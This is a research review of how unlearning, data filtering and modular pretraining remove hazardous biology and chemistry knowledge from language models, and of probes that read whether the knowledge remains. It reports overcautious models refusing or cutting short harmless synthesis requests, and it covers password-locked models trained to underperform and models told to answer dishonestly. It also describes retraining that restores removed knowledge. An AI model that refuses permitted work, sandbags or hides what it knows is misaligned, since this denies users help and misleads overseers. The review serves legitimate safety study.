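Ko and colleagues tested four unlearning methods. The model treated with RMU had unlearned the WMDP biology papers. The models treated with the other three, LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, had unlearned 50 harmful question-and-answer examples about subjects such as drug abuse and weapons. These three methods train the model away from the harmful answers directly, and the researchers stopped each one when a judge model found no harmful replies left.

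For the first set of questions, a language model took keywords from the forget set and wrote harmless questions based on them. A harmful text about mixing two chemicals into a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. Ko and colleagues call the knowledge these questions test "adjacent knowledge". A second model then discarded invalid questions and any answerable from the forget set.

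For the second set, which they call latent knowledge, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. The highest reward, 10, went to valid questions that got a gibberish reply. They kept only questions that received a 10, then filtered out invalid ones and near-duplicates.

A judge model rated every answer from 1 to 10, with 1 usually meaning an incomplete or gibberish reply. Before unlearning, at most 1% of answers in any set scored 1. Afterwards:

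| Method | Adjacent questions scoring 1 | Searched-for questions scoring 1 | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 |

The paper's two main figures, 75.2% of adjacent questions and 98.7% of latent ones, are each the worst result in their column, and they come from different methods.

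The 98.7% is 74 out of 75 questions, all of which a search had picked because the RMU model had already answered them with gibberish. The figure mainly shows that the failures were repeatable, not that the model fails almost every question. For RMU, the search stayed close to the topic, with questions about vaccines, viral genetics and the detection of viruses. One simply asked how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry, and the model replied with a string of disconnected words.

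The other methods failed on more distant subjects. After unlearning with GAKL, the model answered a question about recognising edible mushrooms by repeating the word "here". These cases show that such failures happen, but ordinary users might seldom run into them.

The adjacent figures are closer to a failure rate, because the questions came from keywords rather than a search for failures. For RMU, though, they may understate the loss of harmless knowledge. The biology papers in its forget set contained a lot of ordinary science, and the filter removed any question that could be answered from them. Ko and colleagues' definition counts forgetting a fact from those papers as intended, even if the fact is harmless. Together, the filter and the validity check cut the questions from 1,000 to 105.

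The RMU model's answers to adjacent questions also tended to fail completely or not at all. About 48 of the 105 answers scored 1, and the average for all 105 was 4.5. The other 57 must therefore have averaged about 7.4, close to the whole set's average of 7.8 before unlearning. Any user would notice a reply made of disconnected words, unlike the thin answers that a cautious reward might produce.

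Some of the damage may come from how long the training ran. Ko and colleagues saved the LLMU model at several points:

| Training step | Harmful replies on the forget set | Adjacent average | Adjacent questions scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 7.2 | 0% |
| 600 | 4% | 7.0 | 0.6% |
| 740 | 0% | 3.4 | 38.5% |

By step 600, the model gave harmful replies to about two of the 50 examples, and its adjacent answers were almost intact. Eliminating those last two replies took 140 more steps and halved the adjacent score. A model that produces gibberish also gives no harmful answers, so stopping only at zero harmful replies may select a broken model. However, the search could still find failing questions at the earlier points.

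### A study that found little damage

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, reached nearly the opposite result. They applied Safe Unlearning to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. This method lowers the probability of harmful answers to 100 questions from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse those questions. It also trains on 1,000 ordinary multi-turn conversations to preserve general ability.

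For each harmful question and answer, Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o write a harmless question that needed similar knowledge. For example, a request to contaminate a city's water supply led to a question about how a water supply system works. Llama gave detailed and useful answers to 97 of the 100 harmless questions, and Mistral to 99.

The two studies tested different kinds of unlearning. RMU's forget set was the literature of a scientific field, which contains many facts that a model also needs to answer harmless questions. Safe Unlearning targeted particular harmful answers, such as the steps of a theft, and a model needs very little of that information to explain how a cash machine works. The harmless questions in Zhang and colleagues' study were also mostly general knowledge, which appears in thousands of places in pretraining data. Few of them were as close to the target as college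 virology is to hazardous virology.

NPOGD is a closer comparison because it uses the same kind of forget loss as Safe Unlearning, also on a small set of harmful answers. NPOGD produced very poor replies to 31.7% of adjacent questions, while Safe Unlearning failed to help on 1% to 3%. The retain text may explain part of the gap. Ko and colleagues used 817 items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that covers little of what a chat model does, while Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 full conversations. General performance fell sharply when Zhang and colleagues removed the training on conversations, and both models answered harmful questions with meaningless repetition when they removed the refusal training.

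The two studies also used different versions of Mistral and questions written in different ways, and these differences could matter as much. Stricter marking probably doesn't explain the gap, because Ko and colleagues counted only the lowest score on their scale as a failure, which should have made failures rarer in their study.

Despite the 97% result, Llama's refusal rate on the harmless XSTest questions rose from 4.0% to 29.6% after Safe Unlearning, and Mistral's rose from 2.8% to 7.2%. The related questions seldom contained alarming words, so a model that had become more likely to refuse questions with such words could still do well on them. Zhang and colleagues describe their check as a first look and leave a systematic study of lost harmless knowledge to later work.

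### Is the damage built into the knowledge?

Removing hazardous virology from a model also removes harmless virology, but the amount varies, which suggests the two are at least partly separable. RMU reduced accuracy on WMDP biology to between 31% and 34% on all three models, but accuracy on harmless virology questions fell by 35 points on Yi and only 16 on Mixtral. Still, corrected for guessing, Mixtral's virology score fell from a third to an eighth.

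The damage also varies between runs of the same method on the same model. Ko and colleagues ran LLMU three times, updating all the model's weights instead of the small set of added weights they trained in their main experiments. The average score on adjacent questions fell from 7.3 to 5.2 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of about two points. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, barely changed. Because the target knowledge was the same each time, much of the difference between runs must come from chance in training.

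Restoring a model's answers to adjacent harmless questions also brought back some harmful replies. Ko and colleagues took a model unlearned with LLMU and trained it on the questions it had failed. With ordinary training, the average score on adjacent questions recovered fully, to 7.5, and harmful replies rose from 0% to 10%. A gentler method that matched the original model's word probabilities also restored the adjacent answers, but harmful replies rose to 90%. Both recoveries were measured on the same adjacent questions used in training, so they are weak evidence of recovery on other harmless questions. After the ordinary training, 65.5% of the questions found by a new search still scored 1.

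Ko and colleagues also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again from the start. Over three rounds, the share of adjacent questions scoring 1 fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, rose to 65.2%, then fell to 27.6%. Harmful replies stayed at zero throughout. The researchers conclude that fixing known holes tends either to bring back harmful content or to open new holes. The first round shows that the same method can give much better results, but the improvement did not last through the later rounds.

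All of these experiments start with a trained model and damage part of it. A better test of whether the loss of harmless knowledge is unavoidable is to compare models that never learned the hazardous material with models that did.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. To filter the data, they used a classifier to score every pretraining document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. Both sets had the same number of documents, so a difference between the models would not come from the amount of text.

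At the threshold they chose, WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above chance:

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.67.

Chen and colleagues combined MMLU's biology and chemistry questions into one score, since an overly aggressive filter would hurt these subjects first. That score did not drop significantly, and neither did the scores for MMLU as a whole, code or prose. Mathematics results were noisier across thresholds but also showed no significant drop at the chosen one. Stricter filters mainly hurt performance in natural science.

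This result supports the idea that a method can remove hazardous knowledge and spare harmless knowledge nearby, but it is a weak test. The unfiltered model scored only 33.7% on WMDP, or about 12% after correcting for guessing, so there was little hazardous knowledge to separate from the harmless kind. The filtered model's corrected score was about 8%. By comparison, RMU removed about 84% of Zephyr's above-chance score in WMDP biology, and a smaller removal should do less damage nearby. A pooled score for biology and chemistry could also hide a loss in a smaller subject such as virology, where RMU had its worst effect. Chen and colleagues also tested several thresholds on the same benchmarks before choosing one, which could make the chosen threshold look better than it would on new questions.

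Choosing a filter was also harder than the classifier scores suggested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, was the best of six classifiers at sorting artificial test documents. But when Chen and colleagues used it as a second check on documents that the main filter had flagged, the combined filter slightly raised the model's WMDP score. They suspect that real documents differ too much from artificial ones. Filters can also mistakenly remove harmless documents, such as virology papers, which the model then never learns from.

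Chen and colleagues did not test whether retraining would bring the hazardous knowledge back. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a separate study later published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested this. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, it found that filtering also makes open-weight models safer when somebody deliberately retrains them on harmful text. Resistance to retraining matters more for these models than for a model behind a company's website, because anyone can download them and change their weights.

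Unlearning after training is easier to reverse. After Li and colleagues applied the first version of their unlearning method to Mistral-7B, retraining the model on the cybersecurity forget set restored its WMDP cybersecurity score. A later section covers whether such a recovery means the knowledge was never removed.

### Confining a field to a removable module

Filtering produces one model that nobody, including a vaccine researcher, can use for the removed subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. This method confines knowledge of each dual-use field to its own part of the model, which a developer can then switch off.

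Each layer of a language model contains a block of artificial neurons that does much of its processing. GRAM keeps this as a core block and adds a small extra block, or module, for each dual-use field. The output of a layer's blocks is then

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where h_in is the incoming state, E₁ is the core block, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if a block is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on.

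When the training text is about virology, the model uses both its shared weights and the virology module to predict the next word. Training always updates the module but updates the shared weights only some of the time, so most of the new knowledge collects in the module. Raising the setting that controls how often the shared weights are updated makes the model better at virology, but more of that knowledge remains after the developer removes the module. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the model's general ability doesn't depend on which modules are present.

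Roland and colleagues measure the result with a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training a standard model, trained on everything, had completed when it reached the tested model's prediction error on some kind of text. Suppose the standard model trained for 100,000 steps, and a GRAM model without its virology module predicts virology text as well as the standard model did after 40,000. The GRAM model's compute ratio for virology is 0.4. A ratio of 1 means that a model matches the finished standard model.

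The first test of GRAM used a small model trained on two million children's stories sorted into 48 topics, with four topics in modules. On the topics it was meant to keep, GRAM's ratio was 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one removed topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. Even a model that had never seen a story about a deadline could predict one fairly well, because such stories mostly require ordinary language. Performance on general stories dropped slightly, with ratios of 0.94 for GRAM and 0.96 for filtering.

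The more realistic test used a model with 800 million weights. It learned from 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million in each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues report that switching off a module removed the model's knowledge of that field nearly as well as never training on it. Performance on general text stayed close to the standard model's. Virology performance was as good with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, so one training run gives 16 possible combinations of modules.

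Then they retrained each model on a small sample from the removed fields, about half a million tokens per field, or roughly 1% of the original text:

| Method | After the small retraining |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removed fields stayed far behind |
| GRAM, modules off | About as resistant as filtering |
| LoRA, which adds the fields to a filtered model as removable parts | About as resistant as filtering |
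| MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training | Recovered almost to the standard model's level |

This is a mild attack, and Roland and colleagues, citing *Deep Ignorance* among others, expect even filtered models to partly recover the hazardous knowledge when an attacker has much more data or computing power. But all four methods were tested with the same retraining, and only the one that edited a finished model failed to keep the hazardous knowledge out.

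In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the compute ratio for removed virology fell as the models grew, while performance on general text stayed close to the standard model's. In absolute terms, though, a larger model without its virology module still predicted virology text better than a smaller one did.

GRAM also did better than filtering when half of the training text had no labels. Filtering can remove only labelled text, so unlabelled virology papers stayed in the filtered model's general training data. GRAM trained on unlabelled text with every module on, and the virology module still absorbed much of the virology. Real text collections are rarely labelled perfectly, so this advantage may matter more in practice than the close match under ideal conditions.

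The evidence on neighbouring subjects is weaker than these results suggest. The general score is a single average over web text, code and scientific papers, so a drop in ordinary molecular biology might barely show in it, just as the drop in virology barely showed in the MMLU average. The virology module also held virology literature in general, so a user without it would, by design, lose much of the harmless virology along with the dangerous part. GRAM's advantage is that a developer could leave the module on for vetted researchers, much as Li and colleagues proposed serving an unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users.

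Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also notes that the experiments measured next-word prediction, not performance on real tasks. Roland and colleagues list instruction training for a GRAM model as an open problem, so it is unclear how such a model would answer a student's question about viruses. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is unsure whether it ever will.

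Anthropic raises a more basic problem that applies equally to filtering and GRAM. Some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. In the invented two-feature example, hazardous and harmless text would then share a single feature, and choosing better training text would not help.

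## Does general chemistry fall along with chemical-weapons knowledge?

There is little evidence that removing knowledge of chemical weapons from a model would also lower its general chemistry scores. It might, since virology scores fell sharply when researchers made models unlearn hazardous biology. But the best-known unlearning study deliberately left chemistry alone, and most of the before-and-after chemistry scores come from models that had unlearned something else.

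### How much the two fields share

A chemist making a painkiller and a chemist making a nerve agent both have to plan a synthesis, purify the product, confirm what it is, and know how volatile and toxic it is. The WMDP questions reflect this. In the first version, Li and colleagues sorted the 412 chemistry questions into eight categories:

| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 130 |
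| Synthesis | 78 |
| Deployment | 65 |
| Miscellaneous | 42 |
| Sourcing materials | 41 |
| Analysis and verification | 21 |
| Purification | 20 |
| Avoiding detection | 15 |

General knowledge, synthesis, purification and analysis make up 249 questions, or 60% of the test, and an ordinary chemistry degree covers all four. The biology questions have no general category and concentrate on specialised areas such as reverse genetics and viral vectors.

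Some of the chemistry questions would interest people who have nothing to do with weapons. *SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) quotes one that asks at what concentration prolonged exposure to phosgene becomes dangerous. Armies used phosgene as a weapon in the First World War, but manufacturers now use it to make plastics, and a factory's safety officer needs to know the answer.

The category names overstate the overlap, though. Li and colleagues use "general knowledge" to mean the basic science of weapons and explosives, which a student could know little about after years of chemistry. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an assessment of 18 models, gives a human baseline of 43.3% on the chemistry questions, from two domain experts working without outside help. After correcting for guessing, they knew about a quarter of the answers. Two people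 are a small sample, but chemists would do far better on an undergraduate exam, so the test must consist largely of specialist facts. A model could lose many of those facts and keep its general chemistry, but losing the skills behind them, such as planning a synthesis, would be more serious.

Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions to measure hazardous knowledge but did not try to remove that knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. For biology, but not for chemistry, they gave examples of knowledge that is mainly useful for attack, such as the history of weapons programmes, which a model could probably lose without getting worse at general biology.

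Their caution was a judgement, not the result of a chemistry experiment. They also thought that most cybersecurity knowledge serves defenders as well as attackers, yet they applied unlearning there, which reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary computer security. They may have expected less benefit in chemistry. In their account, much of the difficulty of a chemical attack is practical, because an attacker has to obtain materials without attracting attention and carry out demanding reactions without a proper laboratory. If those are the main obstacles, removing knowledge from a model does less good.

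### Chemistry when researchers unlearn other fields

RMU, the method that scrambles a model's internal states on hazardous text, therefore came with forget sets for biology and cybersecurity only. The chemistry questions measure the effect on a field that nobody targeted. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared RMU with several other methods, and Li and colleagues had earlier reported the same kind of scores for CUT, RMU's predecessor. Each entry below gives accuracy before and after unlearning.

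| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | MMLU, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CUT (Li and colleagues) | 65.5 → 29.3 | 44.2 → 40.5 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, CUT (Li and colleagues) | 76.3 → 30.9 | 54.4 → 50.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU (Liu and colleagues) | 64.2 → 29.7 | 48.3 → 47.1 | 58.9 → 57.5 |
| Yi-34B, RMU (Liu and colleagues) | 76.2 → 31.0 | 56.9 → 54.7 | 72.8 → 71.0 |
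| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU (Liu and colleagues) | 71.6 → 32.0 | 53.4 → 52.7 | 67.7 → 66.1 |

Chemistry fell in all five comparisons, but far less than biology. With RMU it fell by 1.4 points on average, while MMLU fell by 1.6, so chemistry did no worse than the average subject. With CUT it fell by about four points on both models, or 15 to 17 questions. Differences of that size are hard to interpret, since the untouched Zephyr model's score differed by about as much between the two studies (44.2% in one and 48.3% in the other), perhaps because Li and colleagues had revised the questions in between.

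Liu and colleagues suggest that RMU's ability to unlearn may vary with the subject or with the text available. The text is the more likely reason, since Li and colleagues supplied none for chemistry. The result is fair evidence that unlearning biology and cybersecurity with RMU spares chemistry, but it is no evidence about what unlearning chemical-weapons knowledge would do.

Three older, less precise methods (LLMU, SCRUB and SSD) did lower Zephyr's WMDP chemistry score, by 7 to 15 points. They also cut its MMLU score by 8 to 18 points, so the decline was general rather than specific to chemistry.

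*SoSBENCH* probably offers little evidence that general chemistry falls along with chemical-weapons knowledge. Jiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning may harm performance on science-intensive tasks, but their evidence is a fall of about one point on the whole of MMLU, from 58.1% to 57.1% on Zephyr and from 68.2% to 67.1% on Mixtral. MMLU's 57 subjects include law and history, so the score doesn't measure science alone. Jiang and colleagues also describe the models as having unlearned chemistry, but the MMLU figures match Li and colleagues' RMU results to the decimal. The models are therefore probably the public ones, which had unlearned only biology and cybersecurity.

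Chemistry can account for little of that one-point fall, judging by Li and colleagues' scores for individual subjects. If every MMLU subject counts equally, virology, computer security, college biology and college computer science together account for 0.9 of the 1.0 points Zephyr lost and 0.6 of the 1.1 Mixtral lost. The other 53 subjects, two of them in chemistry, account for the rest. Unless other subjects improved, Zephyr's chemistry scores cannot have dropped by more than a few points.

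Jiang and colleagues' benchmark is more useful here because it uses written answers. It has 3,000 harmful requests, 500 in each of six subjects, and a judge model checks whether each reply breaks a safety policy. The chemistry requests concern substances with the highest ratings for both flammability and instability in a fire-safety standard, so they are mostly about explosives. In chemistry, the rate of violating replies went from 75.0% before unlearning to 77.8% afterwards on Zephyr, and from 67.0% to 65.8% on Mixtral. In biology, it fell from 93.0% to 87.0% on Zephyr and from 79.2% to 57.2% on Mixtral.

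The models apparently went on writing about chemistry much as before, but the measure is coarse. The judge's instructions count a direct answer as a violation even if it is only partly correct, and the judge's labels matched human labels 85% of the time. A model could therefore have lost a fair amount of chemistry knowledge without changing these rates.

The largest chemistry loss in any of this work comes from an experiment on cybersecurity. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) unlearned only cybersecurity from Gemma-2-9B, then estimated how often the model's internal states still pointed to the right answer to a WMDP question. This estimate fell from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry and from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology. Chance is 0.25, so chemistry lost about half of its above-chance signal.

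Dingeto describes chemistry and biology as still readable and treats the drop as specific to cybersecurity. A loss that large in a subject nobody targeted could equally suggest that the drop is not limited to cybersecurity, though the experiment was run only once and the 95% interval for chemistry is 0.42 to 0.59. Biology fell by nearly as much, so general damage is a better explanation than a particular link between computer security and chemistry. The internal signal may also weaken without the answers getting worse, because unlearning changes the states that the method reads. That could explain why the chemistry answers in Liu and colleagues' test barely changed, though the models and training also differed.

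Dingeto's chemistry questions came from WMDP, so the drop concerns knowledge of weapons and explosives. We cannot tell from it whether Gemma also became worse at general chemistry, such as balancing equations.

### Removing chemical-weapons knowledge itself

Chen and colleagues' pretraining filter is the closest to a direct test, because chemical weapons were among its targets. The combined score for biology and chemistry held steady, which suggests that filtering did not greatly reduce school chemistry knowledge, though the biology results could be hiding a fall in chemistry. The overall WMDP score also does not show how much of the lost hazardous knowledge was chemical.

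Liu and colleagues' own method, ECO, also targeted chemistry, but without changing the model's weights. When a small classifier flags a prompt as belonging to a hazardous field, the system adds random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt, so the model answers a garbled question. On five models with 7 to 236 billion weights, accuracy on the WMDP chemistry questions fell from 48–57% to 23–27%, which is about chance. MMLU scores changed by less than a tenth of a point.

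This looks ideal for school chemistry, since the classifier can hardly have flagged any of MMLU's chemistry questions. It shows that a classifier can tell the two sets of questions apart, but not whether a model's weights store the two kinds of knowledge separately, because ECO never had to separate them.

General questions about hazardous substances did not escape. They make up about 32% of the chemistry set. Suppose ECO had spared them and garbled only the rest. If Yi-34B was equally good at every category, it would then have scored

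0.32 × 56.9 + 0.68 × 25 ≈ 35%.

It scored 24.0%. The same calculation gives a figure 6 to 11 points too high for each of the five models, so ECO must have garbled most of the general questions too. If the phosgene question was among them, a safety officer using such a system would get a random choice from four options, with no refusal as a warning. This is suppression because the knowledge would still be in the model, but the answers would be wrong rather than incomplete.

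The same study tested a cruder form of suppression, in which Liu and colleagues told the models in the prompt not to answer questions in the hazardous fields correctly. On Yi-34B, accuracy on the WMDP chemistry questions fell from 56.9% to 36.0%, but the MMLU score also fell, from 72.8% to 61.0%. Chemistry can explain only a small part of the MMLU drop, because getting every question wrong in its two chemistry subjects would have lowered an equally weighted average by only about 2.5 points. The instruction had therefore also lowered accuracy on many topics it did not cover. The other four models lost between 1 and 6 points on MMLU. None of the lost points reflect lost knowledge, but the size of the effect will not carry over to safety training, which is much more elaborate than a one-line prompt.

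### Models that know the chemistry and still decline

Stricter models do not obviously score lower on chemistry tests, as we might expect if safety training wore away knowledge of chemistry itself. GPT-4 scored 59.7% on the WMDP chemistry questions in Li and colleagues' first version. By July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab measured 79.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 78.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and 77.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Although these three scores were within 2.2 points of each other, versions of the same models gave violating replies to 34%, 83% and 60% of Jiang and colleagues' chemistry requests, respectively.

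The contrast is sharper in biology, where Shanghai AI Lab measured both refusals and WMDP scores on the same models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning refused 95.6% of the SOSBench requests and scored 87.1% on WMDP biology, while DeepSeek-V3 refused 12.8% and scored 84.4%.

Comparisons like these can rule out only a very large loss, because the models differ in size, data and training, and none is compared with itself before safety training. A strict model might have scored several points higher without that training.

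Models also seem to hold back on particular topics rather than on chemistry as a whole. Jiang and colleagues' pharmacology requests include synthesising controlled drugs, which needs many of the same skills as making an explosive. GPT-5 violated the policy on 12% of the chemistry requests and 42% of the pharmacology ones, and 25 of the 26 general-purpose models did so more often in pharmacology. Jiang and colleagues note that earlier safety benchmarks covered pharmacology less. A model that had learned to be wary of chemical synthesis in general would probably not show such a gap, although the two sets of requests differ in other ways too.

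A safe reply can also mean that the model did not know the answer. To estimate how often, Jiang and colleagues asked five models whether they had the knowledge to answer harmless questions involving the scientific terms in each harmful request. If a model answered yes, the researchers counted its safe reply as "harmless-known", and otherwise as "harmless-unknown". Most of the safe replies were harmless-known, and they conclude that the models usually declined despite having the knowledge.

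The question covers nearby harmless knowledge, so it bears on whether that knowledge survives safety training, but it records only the model's self-report. A model can answer yes and then get the facts about a compound wrong, and safety training might also change the yes-or-no answer. Knowing harmless facts about a substance also doesn't imply knowing how to carry out the harmful request. Because the judge counts a partly correct attempt as a violation, a poorly informed attempt could be counted as unsafe, which would make ignorance look rarer than it is. A better check would be to ask the model the harmless questions and grade its answers.

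Direct before-and-after figures for safety training usually measure willingness to answer, across all topics at once. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes reinforcement learning for safety that lowered the share of harmless requests the model answered by 10.5% in relative terms. The share then rose by 9.9% when Reflection, the model's developer, merged the safety-trained model with one trained for ability, so it ended within 2% of where it had started. These figures don't isolate chemistry, and a vague answer could count the same as a full one.

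### Why multiple-choice scores miss thin answers

Nearly all the chemistry scores above come from multiple-choice tests. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such tests measure whether a model retains hazardous knowledge, not whether it would convey that knowledge helpfully. The same limit applies to harmless chemistry, and single-letter answers can also hide refusals.

In an invented example, a model correctly picks recrystallisation when a multiple-choice question asks how best to purify a solid that contains a little of a more soluble impurity. A student then asks how to purify some benzoic acid, a common teaching compound. The model replies that recrystallisation works well and that a melting point will show whether the product is pure. Both statements are true, but the student still doesn't know which solvent to use, how much of it to heat, when to filter, how fast to cool the solution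 or what to wash the crystals with. If safety training had taught the model to stop there whenever a question involved purification, its multiple-choice score would not change.

Wang and colleagues found a gap of this kind in real chemistry when they tested commercial models. Muse Spark 1.1 did well on short questions about molecules but refused most requests to plan the synthesis of harmless ones, and GPT-5.5 often stopped partway. This is the most direct evidence that safety measures affect ordinary chemistry, because the molecules were benign and the models left out what a working chemist would need. It is evidence of withholding, and Muse Spark's results on the short questions suggest that it still had much of the underlying knowledge. Other models answered the same requests in full, so safety does not require this withholding.

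### What comes from chemistry and what comes from biology

Three findings concern chemistry directly. Some commercial models withhold practical detail about harmless molecules, and the evidence for this is good, although it covers one benchmark. Unlearning biology and cybersecurity with RMU barely lowers scores on multiple-choice chemistry questions, but the evidence comes from three models, all weak by current standards. A filter aimed at the WMDP chemistry questions also removes general facts about dangerous substances, though this finding depends on a rough calculation.

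The evidence for the stronger claim, that a model loses general chemistry when a developer removes its knowledge of chemical weapons, comes almost entirely from biology. In their main results, Li, Liu and Jiang and their colleagues include high-school and college chemistry only in the full MMLU average, and Chen and colleagues combine it with biology. Shanghai AI Lab ran part of ChemBench, a chemistry benchmark, but only on finished models.

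College biology may also be a better comparison for general chemistry than virology, which is a small, specialised subject close to the unlearning target. RMU damaged virology far more than it damaged college biology. School and undergraduate chemistry are closer to college biology in breadth, and the kind of general reference text used to protect a model's other knowledge contains plenty of both. The chemical counterparts of virology would be toxicology or the chemistry of organophosphates, the family that includes both pesticides and nerve agents. If chemistry behaves like biology, unlearning would badly damage those subjects but barely lower the average for general chemistry.

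Breadth does not guarantee that a subject will survive the unlearning of a related one, however. When Liu and colleagues used RMU to unlearn economics, physics and law from Zephyr, they also tested a related subject for each. Econometrics fell from 47.4% to 41.2% and mathematics from 34.6% to 29.2%, but jurisprudence fell from 74.1% to 37.0%. Chemistry could follow any of these patterns. The reasoning that a chemist uses to make a nerve agent is ordinary organic chemistry, so there is reason to expect a loss closer to that of jurisprudence if an unlearning method targeted the reasoning as well as the facts.

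MMLU would be a poor way to detect the most likely damage, because none of its 57 subjects is toxicology. ChemBench has 675 questions on toxicity and chemical safety, and the highest score Shanghai AI Lab recorded on them was 47.7%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning. Finding out how much of the other 52% is chemistry Claude never learned, rather than knowledge suppressed by safety training, would require testing a helpful-only version of the same model.

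## Can a model's internal states show that it still knows the answer?

If a chemistry answer leaves out a fact, researchers who have the model's weights can look for that fact in its internal states. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier or decoder that reads information from those states. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save its states at one layer, and train the probe to predict the answers from the saved numbers. The model itself stays unchanged. For a question with four options, a linear probe computes a score for each option,

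score of option j = w_j · h + b_j,

where h is the state and training sets w_j and b_j. It then picks the highest. If it is right on new questions much more than 25% of the time, the states must carry information about the answers.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a probe's accuracy as a lower bound on the information in an internal state, provided we compare it with the score the probe would get if the state didn't contain that information. High accuracy is therefore evidence that the model has the knowledge, even if its output is wrong, but low accuracy is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the probe may have read the wrong layer or been too simple.

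Models also know more than they write when no safety measure is involved. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) paired correct answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. On about 1,700 questions about things like spouses and record labels, a linear probe beat every scoring method based on the model's output probabilities. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Finding that a model knows a fact it did not write is therefore not enough to blame safety training.

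### Linear probes after unlearning

Li and colleagues used probes to check whether unlearning had removed hazardous knowledge or only hidden it. They applied CUT, the first version of their method, to Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. At every layer, they then trained a four-way linear probe on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested it on the other half. Every probe was only slightly more accurate than guessing, and they concluded that CUT does more than mask the knowledge.

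The result rules out little beyond one simple kind of hiding, in which the answer stays easy to read from the model's internal states until the last layers but does not appear in the output. The probe was trained on only several hundred biology questions, while each Zephyr state contains 4,096 numbers, so it could easily have fitted the training questions without learning a pattern that worked on new ones. CUT also works by distorting the states that the probe reads.

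### Recognising the true answer among decoys

Dingeto's Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR) is based on the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones, such as the stolen watch among other pieces of jewellery. If the suspect's body reacts more strongly to the true detail, the suspect probably recognises it, whatever they claim.

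PIR treats the wrong options of a multiple-choice question as the decoys. It reads the model's state at the last token of each option, at one layer. From questions the model answers correctly under normal conditions, it then computes a recognition direction:

w = average over known questions of (state at the correct option − average state at the wrong options).

The subtraction cancels what the options have in common, such as the topic. For a new question, each option j gets the score

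r_j = x_j · w,

where x_j is the state at that option, and PIR takes the highest-scoring option as the one the model recognises.

Suppose each state had only two numbers. In one known question, the correct option's state minus the average wrong option's state is (2, 0), and in another it is (1, 2). The average of these differences, w, is (1.5, 1). A new question has options with states A (1, 1), B (2, 1), C (0, 2) and D (1, 0). Their dot products with w are 2.5, 4.0, 2.0 and 1.5, so PIR picks B, even if the model answered A.

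PIR also needs a baseline for questions the model never knew. Dingeto rotated the answer options through every position and counted a question as known only if the model got it right each time. On the remaining questions, PIR's accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40 across eight models, slightly above chance, perhaps because a question the model gets right in three of four positions still counts as unknown.

When a model lies on a two-option question, the truth is the option it did not give, so a probe can succeed by reading the output and reversing it. One such probe scored 0.985. As a control, Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones. Its score fell to chance, while PIR's comparison between options still worked.

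When Dingeto told the eight models to answer against what they knew, PIR picked the right option 70% to 87% of the time. Results were stronger on two versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had built. One was password-locked, meaning it was trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. The other had undergone circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own processing on forbidden topics. The table compares them with models before and after unlearning. NPO is an unlearning method that trains a model away from particular answers.

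| Model | PIR accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, password-locked | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B, circuit-broken | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B before RMU | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2-9B after RMU | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before unlearning | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RMU | 0.36 | 0.35 |
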